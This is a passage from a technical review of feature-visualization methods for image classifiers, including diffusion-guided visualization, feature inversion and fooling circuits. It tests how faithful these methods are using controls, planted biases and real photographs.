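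The second study used the task with covered photographs and 42 participants. For nine hidden neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The researchers report no results for people who saw no visualization. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, such people were right 83% of the time in one version of the task, so the visualizations may account for only a small part of these scores.

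Neither study nor any of the other comparisons included a diffusion method. Görgün and colleagues suggest using diffusion models to make the images photorealistic, but warn that a generator could add its own artifacts.

### The prior inside VITAL

VITAL has no generator, but its reference photographs still act as a strong prior because they specify in detail what the features should look like. Görgün and colleagues showed how much these photographs matter in an experiment with ResNet50, where they added photographs from other classes to the reference set and left the classifier unchanged.

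| Photographs from other classes | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47% |

The images became less recognizable, but the classifier under study remained almost perfectly accurate on them. So part of what is visible in the images depends on the choice of photographs, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show this dependence.

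Relevance weighting should reduce this problem, but the class images in the main tests don't use it. They match everything that typical photographs of the class contain, including features that the classifier detects in an early layer and later ignores. With relevance weighting, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between making images easy to understand and making them faithful to the classifier.

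The choice of reference photographs can also help separate the different things a unit responds to. One ResNet50 channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, which MACO tends to mix in a single image. VITAL groups the channel's top patches into clusters and uses each cluster as a separate reference set, producing one image for each. It can only show kinds of content that appear among those patches. DiG-IN shares this limitation because it takes its starting prompts from top photographs.

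### Training a diffusion model to invert features

Feature inversion starts with the activations a photograph produces in some layer and looks for other images that produce the same activations. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trains a diffusion model to do this, using the last feature map before the classifier averages over positions. In ResNet50, this map is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, so it records roughly where each feature occurs.

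A ControlNet, an extra network originally developed for inputs such as depth maps, feeds the classifier's feature map into a small version of Stable Diffusion. The diffusion model's own weights stay fixed. The ControlNet contains trainable copies of some of the diffusion model's blocks, which receive the feature map and add their outputs to those of the original blocks. The layers that connect the two networks start with all weights at zero, so the diffusion model behaves normally when training begins. Each training step mixes an ImageNet photograph with noise, gives the ControlNet the classifier's feature map of the original photograph and adjusts the ControlNet so that the diffusion model predicts the noise better.

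The text prompt is always the same general request for a high-quality image, so it doesn't reveal the class. Generation needs no gradient from the classifier, but training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards, and every new classifier or layer needs its own ControlNet.

Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs for each of three classifiers. Cosine similarity compares the feature vectors of the photograph and the reconstruction, and is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The next two columns give the share of reconstructions for which the classifier's top prediction, or one of its top five, matched its top prediction for the photograph.

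| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same top prediction | Original prediction in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |

The positions are essential. When the ControlNet received only averages over the whole grid, cosine similarity fell to 0.09–0.18, and the top prediction stayed the same for only 18–23% of images.

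Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resembled the photographs even in colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 usually kept the subject and layout but not the exact colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the classifiers' features. How well each ControlNet learned its task could also be part of the reason.

Label agreement is limited evidence of a faithful reconstruction, because an image can get the right label without reproducing much of the feature map. When the same diffusion model generated images from class names alone, ResNet50 recognized 68% of them, more than the 63% agreement for reconstructions from its own features. The recognition rates for images generated from class names were 71% for ConvNeXt and 72% for SwinV2. The cosine similarities are also well below 1, so some of what appears in a reconstruction may not match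 the features it came from.

### Changing a feature before decoding

FeatInv can also show what happens to an image when a concept in the feature map becomes weaker. Neukirch and colleagues use an existing method to divide the feature map $\phi$ into parts $\phi_i$ that each belong to one concept. They then reduce the part for concept $c$ to a quarter of its strength:

$$\phi' = \phi - 0.75\,\phi_c.$$

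The diffusion model generates one image from $\phi$ and one from $\phi'$, using the same starting noise for both. The program measures how much each pixel's colour differs, repeats this for five noise patterns and takes the median. For photographs of indigo buntings, three concepts in ConvNeXt corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves.

Neukirch and colleagues also tried strengthening concepts, but this worked less well, they suspect because it creates feature values larger than any the ControlNet saw in training. Weakening a concept can also produce a combination of features that no photograph has. The diffusion model may then change other parts of the picture to keep it looking natural, and these changes would look like part of the concept.

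Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid diffusion for this purpose because repeated denoising makes it less certain that a visible change reflects the feature. They use a decoder that turns the features of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 directly into an image. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that are each rarely active, supplies the direction $w_k$ of feature $k$. If $z_k$ is the feature's activation in one patch of the image, the patch's representation $h$ becomes

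$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k.$$

A value of $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, lower values weaken the feature and higher values strengthen it.

One test measured whether the decoded images help predict a feature's activation on new photographs. A vision-language model was given evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two similar photographs activated it more. For DINOv3 on a collection of North American birds, the model was 73.0% accurate when given photographs with high and low activations, and 74.8% accurate when also given the decoded images. On ImageNet, adding the decoded images lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. The decoded images therefore seem to add a little information about fine distinctions, such as how dense a pattern is, but photographs provide most of the information.

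### Typical images and extreme images

Inversion and maximization answer different questions. If $f$ is the network up to the chosen layer, inversion aims to sample from

$$p(x \mid f(x) = \phi),$$

the natural images that share a given set of features, whereas maximization looks for the single image with the highest $a(x)$. Suppose a photograph of a zebra activates a stripe unit at 5. Inversion should give other images that also activate it at about 5, while maximization may continue to 15 or 20, even if no photograph goes that high.

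In principle, repeated samples from an inversion model show which information the classifier discards. If the reconstructions have the same features but different background colours, the colour doesn't affect those features. With FeatInv, however, such variation could also come from inaccurate reconstruction, so one would need to check that the features match.

Inversion doesn't isolate what activates one unit, because the feature map describes the whole image. A reconstruction of the zebra will contain the grass if any feature records it, whether or not the stripe unit responds to grass. Maximization targets one unit, but pushes its activation beyond the normal range. Zhou and colleagues classify VITAL as activation maximization, although it is closer to inversion in that its loss never rewards activations above those of the reference photographs.

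### Fooling circuits

An image that produces an extreme activation in a unit may reveal little about how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their normal behaviour.

Their fooling circuit exploits the fact that a pixel search starts from noise and never looks like a photograph. A small added network outputs $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for visualizations. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that detects feathers and $D$ that of a unit that detects doughnuts. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes

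$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

With $k = 100$, a photograph with $F = 8$ and $D = 1$ gives $B = 0$ and $C = 8$, so the new unit $A$ behaves as a feather detector. During a pixel search, $E = 0$. This makes $C = 0$, so the gradient comes only from $D$ and the search produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to every class output of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They could swap the visualizations of classes or replace one with the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A diffusion prior would make the circuit harder to build, since $E$ would have to distinguish generated images from photographs. But it wouldn't rule the circuit out, because someone could train $E$ on images from the same diffusion model.

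A second trick, which needs no such detector, adds units that stay at zero for natural images and switch on only when an activation exceeds its usual range. With these silent units, all 512 visualizations in one layer of a ResNet-50 became nearly identical, while accuracy didn't change. The trick could in principle work against diffusion-based maximization too, because DiG-IN's images also exceeded the usual range. Methods that target the activations of real photographs should be less vulnerable.

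Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a unit's extremes is not enough to predict the rest of its behaviour. Suppose its activation can range from 0 to 10, and someone has the images that produce those two extremes. Guessing 5 for every other image can't be wrong by more than 5. No other rule guarantees a smaller error for all neural networks, because two networks can share both extremes and differ completely in between. This is a worst-case result, so MACO may still help people predict activations in practice, but whether it does has to be tested.

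### Do visualizations follow the same internal path?

People don't normally build networks to deceive users, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar problem in an unaltered Inception-V1. If an image made for the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

They measured this in every layer with a rank correlation, which is high if two images activate the same units most strongly. Let $s_{\text{vis}}$ be the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, $s_{\text{same}}$ that between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes. The normalized similarity is

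$$S = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, $S$ is 0.2. A value of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do.

For visualizations made with the Fourier method, the similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in early layers, which respond to colours and simple textures, but it continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. An unfamiliar style of image doesn't seem to explain the difference. NINCO contains photographs of objects that belong to no ImageNet class, yet in most layers, photographs from the same NINCO class still activated more similar units than the visualizations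 did.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence is convincing for the images they tested, but they used only one network, one visualization method and ten classes. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) found a related effect with almost white images, optimized so that an image encoder would represent them much like a target image. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. The encoder apparently produced similar representations of the two images in different ways.

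No one seems to have published path check results for diffusion-guided images. These images would probably do better than the Fourier method's in the early and middle layers, because their edges, colours and textures are closer to those of photographs. VITAL's images would also have an advantage, because VITAL directly matches activations in several layers.

But passing the check would not be enough to show that a visualization is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow contributes nothing to the unit's activation.

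## When the image comes from the diffusion model and not from the classifier

A visualization that shows a cow for a unit that responds only to grass is a case of prior dominance: the image prior, not the classifier, determines most of the content people see. The activation gives no warning, because the picture does contain grass. The prior can also cause the opposite error and leave out something that strongly affects the unit. Both errors follow from the distribution that guided diffusion approximates,

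$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(\lambda\,a(x)),$$

and a case simple enough to solve exactly shows how large they can be.

### A case with Gaussian features

Suppose that $x$ is a single feature of an image. Among natural images it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the unit's activation is $a(x) = s\,x$, where the slope $s$ is the weight that the classifier gives the feature. Completing the square gives

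$$\log q(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \lambda s x + \text{const} = -\frac{(x-\lambda s\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}.$$

Guidance therefore shifts the feature by $\lambda s\sigma^2$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The shift depends on the classifier through $s$ and on the prior through $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the unit responds to two independent features, background brightness and stripe spacing. Brightness varies a lot between photographs ($\sigma = 1$), and the unit's slope for it is 1. Spacing hardly varies ($\sigma = 0.1$), but the unit's slope for it is 3. Guidance shifts the brightness by $\lambda$ and the spacing by only $3 \times 0.01 \times \lambda = 0.03\lambda$. The spacing moves 33 times less even though the unit weights it three times as heavily, so a viewer would conclude that the unit responds to bright backgrounds.

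A larger guidance scale doesn't help, because both shifts grow in proportion to it. A $\lambda$ of 3.3 moves the spacing by one of its standard deviations and the brightness by 3.3 of its own.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the reader wants to know. Across natural images, each feature contributes $s^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of the activation, which is 1 for brightness and 0.09 for spacing. Brightness accounts for 92% of the variance, so the visualization is a fair guide to what makes the unit respond more to one ordinary photograph than to another. It is less useful for an unusual photograph in which the spacing changes by 1, which changes the activation by 3.

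Plain gradient ascent on the features would move the spacing three times as fast as the brightness. But it would also exaggerate every pixel pattern with a steep slope, including the adversarial noise that made a prior necessary. The factor $\sigma^2$ suppresses this noise because photographs almost never contain it, but it also suppresses meaningful features that are rare in photographs.

Features of real photographs are also correlated. With several features, the shift becomes $\lambda\,\Sigma\,s$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $s$ is the list of slopes. Suppose that the amount of grass and the amount of cow in a picture both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The unit has a slope of 1 for grass and 0 for cow. Then

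$$\lambda\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \lambda\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cow grows almost as much as the grass, although the unit doesn't respond to cows at all. Real images aren't Gaussian and classifiers aren't linear, so the numbers are only illustrative. But any prior that has learned which things occur together will have this effect to some degree.

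### Where the outside content comes from

The correlations come from the generator's training images. DVCE, for example, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to explain classifiers that were also trained on ImageNet. If most cows in the shared training images stand on grass, the classifier may rely on grass to recognize cows. The diffusion model would add grass to cows whether or not the classifier relies on it, so the pictures would look the same in both cases.

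A prompt adds content more directly. If it contains the class name, the diffusion model draws its own version of the class. Even a neutral template has some effect. DEXTER's "a picture of a …" leads into a noun, so it suits a class such as "tiger" better than a unit that responds to blur.

The starting point also affects the image, as when DiG-IN takes its first prompt from the photographs that most activate a neuron. Random noise can have a similar effect. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which introduced LDCE, tested this by changing only the random seed and keeping the photograph, the ResNet-50 classifier and the target class the same. In one example, LDCE turned a picture of an alp into a coral reef five times. DDIM is deterministic, but LDCE first adds random noise to the photograph, and that noise influenced which features, large and small, the edit added or removed.

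There may be many ways to turn a mountain into a reef, so this variation isn't necessarily a fault. But a detail that appears in only one of the five images is weak evidence about the classifier. A detail that appears in all five is stronger evidence, though the images also shared a text prompt for the target class, which could explain the repetition.

A helper classifier can contribute features of its own, as the robust classifier does in cone projection. A less obvious helper is CaffeNet, the classifier whose features the GAN prior in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) had learned to turn back into images. The prior's images were best when CaffeNet was also the network under study, and they tended to get worse for networks with less similar architectures. The researchers also considered that gradients might pass less well through deeper networks. Under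 either explanation, a poor image of a ResNet unit didn't show that the unit had learned anything less recognizable. A diffusion model trained only on photographs isn't tied to a particular classifier in this way.

Finally, the visualization can't show a feature that the generator can't produce. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for DiG-IN, and Pennisi and colleagues point it out for the GAN prior. In the Gaussian example, such a feature has $\sigma = 0$ and never moves, however large its slope is.

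### Whether the two contributions can be separated

Fel and colleagues stated the strongest version of the objection in the paper introducing MACO. They grant that learned generators give interpretable images even for large classifiers, but consider it "impossible to disentangle" the generator's contribution from the classifier's. Later in the paper, they say only that the two are difficult to distinguish.

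For the guided images alone, the stronger wording is right. A prior $p$ combined with an activation $a$ produces exactly the same images as a prior equal to $q$ combined with a unit that never responds to anything. No amount of looking at the results can rule out the second explanation. But anyone who has the diffusion model can also sample from $p$, and the ratio of the two densities gives

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{const}.$$

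In the cow example, multiplying the shift by the inverse of the covariance matrix and dividing by $\lambda$ recovers the slopes, 1 for grass and 0 for cow. So in principle, the classifier's effect on the image can be separated from the diffusion model's. Nobody can do this calculation for photographs, because the features and their covariances are unknown and guided sampling only approximates $q$, so researchers have to compare images made under different conditions instead.

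Fel and colleagues also overstate the case when they call visualizations that use only regularizers and random transformations faithful because they depend on nothing but the model under study. Total variation favours smooth images for any model, and MACO fixes the strength of every wave at its ImageNet average. In the Gaussian example, each strength would be a feature with zero variance. MACO adds far less content than a diffusion model, but it still restricts what the image can show.

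One way to reduce the generator's contribution is to withhold the class from it. Augustin and colleagues did this in DVCE and criticized an earlier method for using a GAN that receives the class label, which could introduce a bias. Without a label or prompt, only the classifier's gradient steers the diffusion model toward a zebra. However, the diffusion model still reproduces the correlations it has learned. Once guidance has produced some grass, the model can add a cow without being guided toward one.

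Another reply is to compare the guided image with an unguided one made from the same noise and prompt. This rules out whatever the diffusion model would have drawn anyway, such as Stable Diffusion's typical malformed hands. It doesn't rule out the cow, which appears only under guidance. The comparison shows that the gradient changed the image, but the unit may not respond to everything that changed.

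A third option is to keep the generator fixed and compare classifiers. Augustin and colleagues made DVCE counterfactuals for a Swin transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet. When the target was a church or a stupa (a domed Buddhist monument), most of the changes for all three classifiers were to roofs and towers, which the researchers suggest are the most important features for the classifiers. But all three searches used the same diffusion model and the same robust helper, so the agreement could come from either. Differences between the three classifiers' images are stronger evidence, if they are larger than the differences between random seeds.

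DiG-IN can search for such differences directly. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and a class $y$, Augustin and colleagues maximize

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x),$$

starting from an image that Stable Diffusion makes from the class name. Anything that raises both probabilities equally gains nothing. When $f$ was an adversarially robust vision transformer and $g$ an ordinary one of the same size, the objects kept their shape but became smooth and cartoon-like, with little texture. The robust classifier's confidence rose, while the ordinary one no longer recognized the class. Both had mostly recognized the starting images, so neither the prompt nor Stable Diffusion's usual style explains the missing texture. It reflects a difference between the classifiers, and it fits earlier findings that robust classifiers rely more on shape.

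Other pairs of classifiers differed in more specific ways. A ConvNeXt classified empty wine glasses as "goblet", while a vision transformer classified them as "red wine". A CLIP classifier labeled a waffle as a "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", but a ConvNeXt did not. The CLIP classifier made the same errors on real photographs of these subjects. This suggests that the errors weren't caused only by Stable Diffusion's own CLIP text encoder, which might misread a class name in the same way.

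Similar images for different classifiers are harder to interpret, as the study of macaque neurons by Pierzchlewicz and colleagues shows. They used two types of network to predict the same neurons' responses. With guided diffusion, the images for one type looked more complex and natural than those from pixel search, and more like the images for the other type. Both networks may have captured the same property of the neuron, or the shared prior may have made their images more alike. The researchers mention earlier warnings that adding priors can obscure a model's biases. Even with the shared prior, the preferred patterns were smaller for one type of network, with an average fitted width of 49.6 compared with 55.4 ($p = 0.0078$).

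### What a class name achieves on its own

*DEXTER* gives the clearest measurement of what a prompt can do without the classifier. It compares four kinds of prompt on the 30 ImageNet classes from its ablation study, scoring each by the share of 100 generated images that the robust ResNet-50 assigned to the class.

| Prompt | Classes with core features | Classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
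| Class name only | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5% | 41.2% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 47.7% | 33.2% |
| Prompt optimized by DEXTER | 87.9% | 63.0% |

For classes that the classifier recognizes by core features, optimization gained only 1.5 percentage points over the class name alone. There was little room to improve, since eight of the 15 names, including "lion", "tiger" and "jeep", already reached 100%. A high score on such a class therefore doesn't show that the images contain anything specific to this classifier.

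DEXTER doesn't receive the class name, so it has to find suitable words from the classifier's responses. In that sense, the identity of the class comes from the classifier. But once the prompt contains "tiger", Stable Diffusion supplies the stripes, whiskers and surroundings from its own training, and the classifier may use all of them or only one.

Longer prompts alone don't explain the 20-point gain on spurious classes, because ChatGPT's descriptions did slightly worse than the bare name. Core classes had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, since the optimized prompts closed 35% of the gap to a perfect score on spurious classes and only 11% on core classes. One explanation is that spurious classes depend on context that the bare name doesn't produce but that the search finds through the classifier.

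The scores for individual classes suggest another explanation. When the prompt was only the class name, the classifier recognized none of the images for "howler monkey", "puck" and "balance beam", 6% for "horizontal bar" and "space bar", and 8% for "sunglasses". The other nine spurious classes averaged 70%. Some of the six names are ambiguous or refer to objects that Stable Diffusion may not draw properly. If "horizontal bar" produces some other kind of bar, the classifier correctly rejects the image, and a better prompt fixes the image without revealing anything about the classifier. People could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the rejected images show the object. If the classifier rejects images that clearly show a horizontal bar, that would suggest it relies on the gymnast to recognize the class.

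Results also differ a lot between classes. For eight of the classes, the researchers drew three further sets of 100 images from the optimized prompt. The average was 97% for "miniskirt", against 19% with the bare name, and 79% for "ski", against 56%. For "volleyball", the optimized prompt reached only 55%, against 66%. The three sets for each class gave similar results, so chance in drawing the images explains little of this variation. The differences between classes are a bigger source of uncertainty. If the two sets of scores on spurious classes were independent, the difference of 20 points would have a standard error of about 13. Comparing the scores class by class would be more precise, but the researchers report no such test for these prompts.

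### Starting from a misleading word

To test whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion could carry over into DEXTER's results, the researchers started some searches with a misleading remembered word, such as "lion" for "tiger". The final prompts scored 65.3% on spurious classes and 88.4% on core classes, about the same as without the misleading word. One search for "patio" passed through "restaurant", "school", "house", "pool" and "residence". The researchers conclude that the classifier's guidance helps correct biases from the other models.

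The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the search doesn't get stuck on a bad first word, but even this may have been easy to achieve. DEXTER normally starts with the best loss set to infinity, so the first word BERT tries always replaces the stored word. If the researchers kept that starting value when they inserted "lion", the first update would have replaced the word. The paper doesn't specify which value they used.

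More importantly, BERT and Stable Diffusion were the same with and without the misleading word, so the comparison can't detect any bias that affects both conditions. Suppose Stable Diffusion nearly always draws jeeps on muddy tracks. Both searches would end with "jeep", both sets of images would show mud, and both would get high scores. A report on either set could then describe mud as a feature the classifier uses.

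The score has the same limitation. It measures how often the classifier accepts an image but does not identify which part of the image led it to do so. Testing for bias from Stable Diffusion would require changing Stable Diffusion.

### Changing one part at a time

Five controls would separate much of what the classifier contributes from what the rest of the procedure contributes. Each one leaves a different gap.

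| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Content that appears without the classifier | Content that the prior adds in response to guidance | *DEXTER*; Augustin and colleagues (DiG-IN) |
| Another classifier | Content that stays the same whichever classifier is used | Features that only look shared because the prior is shared | Augustin and colleagues (DVCE); Augustin and colleagues (DiG-IN); Pierzchlewicz and colleagues; *DEXTER* |
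| Random classifier weights | Class features from a helper, a prompt or the prior | Content that the prior adds to a feature the trained classifier does use | Väth and colleagues |
| Another generator | Content tied to one generator | Correlations that both generators have learned | Pennisi and colleagues, in part |
| Several guidance scales | Content that guidance doesn't affect | Irrelevant content that grows together with a relevant feature | Pierzchlewicz and colleagues |

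The unguided baseline takes the least work to run, and a high activation or flip rate means little without it. In DiG-IN, the prompt "water" alone hardly activated the neurons under study, so most of the activation depended on optimization. For DEXTER's core classes, by contrast, the bare class name did almost as well as the optimized prompt.

Randomizing the classifier's weights is a stricter test because it removes only what the classifier has learned and keeps the rest of the procedure. Väth and colleagues expected a random network to produce no meaningful changes, but in their test the robust helper used in cone projection still added some features of the target class. DVCE's normalization makes the test demanding because it gives the random network's gradient the same length as a trained network's. The Gaussian formula suggests that such images might look convincing because multiplying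 even random slopes by the covariance matrix favours the directions in which natural images vary most.

For a hidden unit, the equivalent control would be to visualize units of an untrained network with the same generator and settings. If people found those images as coherent as the ones for trained units, coherence would not be evidence that a unit had learned a feature. The published tests of diffusion-based visualizations of hidden units described so far don't include this control.

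The closest thing to a comparison of generators is the pair of results for CaffeNet's "bee" class, where the GAN prior produces bees and DiffExplainer produces flowers. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the GAN hides the classifier's bias, but their argument also applies to their own method, because a diffusion model reproduces what it has learned too. Both images can score highly for "bee", and the rest of the procedure determines which one the viewer sees. The two methods also search differently, the GAN method over an image code and DiffExplainer over a prompt, so the type of search could explain the difference instead of the prior. A cleaner experiment would use the same search with two diffusion models trained on different photographs.

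Pierzchlewicz and colleagues varied the guidance scale for 150 neurons. They made three images at each of four settings and kept the one with the highest predicted response. A series like this shows which details strengthen as the classifier's influence grows and which were there from the start. But in the Gaussian example, the cow and the grass strengthen in the same proportion at every scale, so even a complete series would not show that the unit ignores the cow.

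If a visualization shows a cow on grass, and the activation stays the same when the cow is removed but the grass is kept, the cow came from the diffusion model's prior. This test checks a single feature that someone already suspects, whereas the five controls check for outside content in general. It also requires an edit that changes nothing else, which is difficult when the same diffusion model makes the edit. Using a classifier with a deliberately planted bias avoids part of this difficulty, because the researchers know in advance which feature the visualization should show.

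## Testing the visualizations against real photographs and planted biases

A visualization of a cow on grass suggests that the unit may respond to cows or to grass. Photographs can distinguish these possibilities because some show cows on beaches and others show empty meadows. Suppose the unit's average activation is 6.0 for cows on grass, 5.9 for grass without cows, 0.5 for cows elsewhere and 0.4 for pictures with neither. Then the unit responds to grass, and the diffusion model added the cow.

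The diffusion model did not generate these photographs, so its tendencies can't affect the result. The test of the details in *DEXTER*'s reports lacks this safeguard, because Stable Diffusion generated those test images too.

### Finding CLIP's errors in photographs

The best example of a test on photographs comes from DiG-IN, in which Augustin and colleagues looked for images on which two classifiers disagree. One was a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which encodes each class name as text and chooses the name that best matches the image, without training on labelled examples of the classes. The other was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. They started from Stable Diffusion's images for a class name and searched for images that only CLIP would assign to that class.

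The results suggested that CLIP accepts images that match only part of a class name or combine its words in the wrong way. It accepted stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge", and the words "space bar" in front of a starry background as the key on a keyboard. To test this, the researchers searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, with phrases such as "an image of an arch bridge". The table gives the probabilities from CLIP and the ConvNeXt, in that order, for two images of each kind.

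| Class | Class name alone | After optimization | Retrieved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | 100% / 51%, 100% / 76% | 100% / 1%, 100% / 0% | 100% / 18%, 100% / 2% |
| Steel arch bridge | 71% / 1%, 86% / 0% | 100% / 0%, 100% / 0% | 98% / 0%, 99% / 0% |
| Wooden spoon | 99% / 93%, 72% / 85% | 98% / 0%, 92% / 4% | 94% / 0%, 99% / 7% |
| Space bar | 9% / 1%, 2% / 0% | 100% / 0%, 99% / 0% | 81% / 0%, 40% / 0% |

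CLIP made all four kinds of error on images that Stable Diffusion had not generated, but the evidence was stronger for some than for others. Augustin and colleagues found many matching pictures for the bridges and spoons, but only a few for "space bar". The ConvNeXt also gave some kinds of waffle a high "waffle iron" probability, likely because waffles often appear with waffle irons in ImageNet.

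The retrieved pictures don't show how common the errors are. The search tool uses CLIP to match text with images, so it favours pictures that its CLIP model scores as close to "arch bridge". Another CLIP model is probably most likely to misclassify these same pictures as "steel arch bridge".

ImageNet's validation photographs don't have this selection problem, and CLIP mistook 14% of the viaducts in them for steel arch bridges. That is only seven of the 50 viaduct photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 26%. Some of the seven may also have ambiguous labels, as did most of the supposed errors of the EVA02-L classifier. Still, the figure shows, as the generated images could not, that CLIP usually doesn't confuse viaducts with steel arch bridges, so "CLIP takes stone arch bridges for steel ones" is too broad. The counterfactuals made from misclassified photographs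 suggest a narrower hypothesis about the shape of the arch. In one of them, changing the bridge lowered the probability of "steel arch bridge" from 82% to 1%.

The bridge is the best-confirmed error, but it is poor evidence that optimization was necessary. The two classifiers already disagreed strongly about the images made from the class name alone, so running both on ordinary Stable Diffusion output could have revealed the problem. The spoons are better evidence because both classifiers accepted the starting images, and only optimization led to a spoon on a wooden table that CLIP accepted and the ConvNeXt rejected.

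Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer produced similar errors for all four classes, although one of the two "wooden spoon" images reached only 26% with CLIP. This is further evidence that the errors come from CLIP rather than the comparison.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that a vision transformer would classify as goblets and a ConvNeXt would not, but the ConvNeXt still gave the two results goblet probabilities of 81% and 68%. Such images may not exist, or the search may have stopped at a local optimum. The opposite search produced images of empty wine glasses that only the ConvNeXt classified as goblets. The researchers retrieved real pictures only for CLIP's errors, so they did not test whether this difference holds for real wine glasses.

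### Changing the background of a photograph

Another test changes only the suspected feature in a photograph. DiG-IN's neuron counterfactuals do this by adding or removing the sand around a fiddler crab. Augustin and colleagues did the same with dry grass, using a neuron that people had labelled as spurious for "prairie chicken".

The table gives the neuron's activation, followed by the probability of the class.

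| Photograph | Neuron lowered | Original | Neuron raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab 1 | 0.02, 4% | 2.24, 93% | 5.74, 99% |
| Fiddler crab 2 | 0.17, 16% | 1.31, 86% | 3.10, 95% |
| Prairie chicken 1 | 0.08, 1% | 3.23, 87% | 5.88, 97% |
| Prairie chicken 2 | 0.32, 0% | 3.28, 57% | 6.78, 80% |

The animals barely changed, so the loss of sand or grass most likely caused the drops. An edited photograph is stronger evidence than an image generated from scratch, because the original photograph provides a baseline and most of the object's appearance.

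A higher activation also doesn't make an image a better explanation. Feature attack, the older method that optimizes pixels, raised the crab neuron's activation to about 10, but the probability of "fiddler crab" fell to 0% and the images showed mostly artificial patterns.

The edits don't prove that this one neuron caused the whole change in the decision. In the first crab photograph, the class probability $p$ fell from 93% to 4%, so the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ fell by about 5.8, while the neuron's activation fell by 2.22. The neuron feeds directly into the logit, so if nothing else had changed, its weight would be $5.8/2.22 \approx 2.6$. A smaller weight would mean that other neurons also responded to the missing sand or to some side effect of the edit. Readers could separate these contributions if the weight were reported.

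Further examples in the appendix, with six photographs for each neuron, are less uniform. Removing the feature lowered the probability of "fiddler crab" to 34% or less in all six photographs. But when Augustin and colleagues lowered the activation of a neuron labelled as spurious for "gondola", the probability of that class stayed at 87% or higher in five of six, apparently because the gondola itself was enough for the classifier.

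Raising a spurious neuron's activation made the class less likely in five of six photographs of bees. In one of them, the probability fell from 55% to 22%. A background feature can support several classes, so adding more of it may help another class more. One neuron, for example, had been labelled as spurious for both "great white shark" and "albatross". A visualization of such a neuron can correctly identify a background feature, but the viewer can't tell from it which decision will change.

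### Measuring where the neuron responds

Augustin and colleagues also measured whether neurons labelled as spurious respond to the background in these edited images. They outlined the object in each image using a segmentation model with manual corrections, and excluded images in which the object had disappeared or filled the frame. They then made a heatmap with HiResCAM, which uses gradients to locate what activates a neuron. The score is the share of the heatmap outside the object, ranging from 0 if the response comes entirely from the object to 1 if it comes entirely from the background.

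| Class | Neuron labelled as spurious | Neuron labelled as core |
|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Fiddler crab | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Great white shark | 0.77 | – |
| American alligator | 0.83 | – |
| Koala | – | 0.33 |
| Leonberg (a dog breed) | – | 0.31 |

The two groups don't overlap, which supports the labels. The scores for core neurons are probably too high, because the method protects the object, so the search has to raise the activation by changing the background. That may be why up to half of a core neuron's response was outside the animal.

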